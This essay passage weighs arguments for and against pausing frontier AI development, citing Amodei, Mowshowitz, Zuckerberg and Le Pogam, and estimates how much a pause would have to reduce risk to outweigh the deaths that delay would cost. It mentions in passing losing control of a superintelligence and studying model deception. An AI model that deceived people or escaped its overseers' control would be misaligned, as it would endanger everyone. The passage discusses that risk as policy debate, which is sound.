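Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the argument about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

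Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. This would be reasonable if an accident harmed only the company's customers, who could sue or leave, but nobody could do either after losing control of a superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises the better objection that Amodei devotes many pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could stop it.

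The benefits are the most serious reason to hurry. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. But a disaster that killed everyone alive today would cause 8.2 billion deaths, about 550 times as many. On these illustrative figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of that disaster by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

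Whether a delay would achieve even that depends on how people used it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, and that developers could learn far more from today's models. A year in which every leading developer worked on alignment could plausibly reduce the risk by much more than 0.2 points. If only the most careful developer stopped, the others would reach superintelligence almost as soon as they would have without the pause, and the year might not reduce the risk at all.
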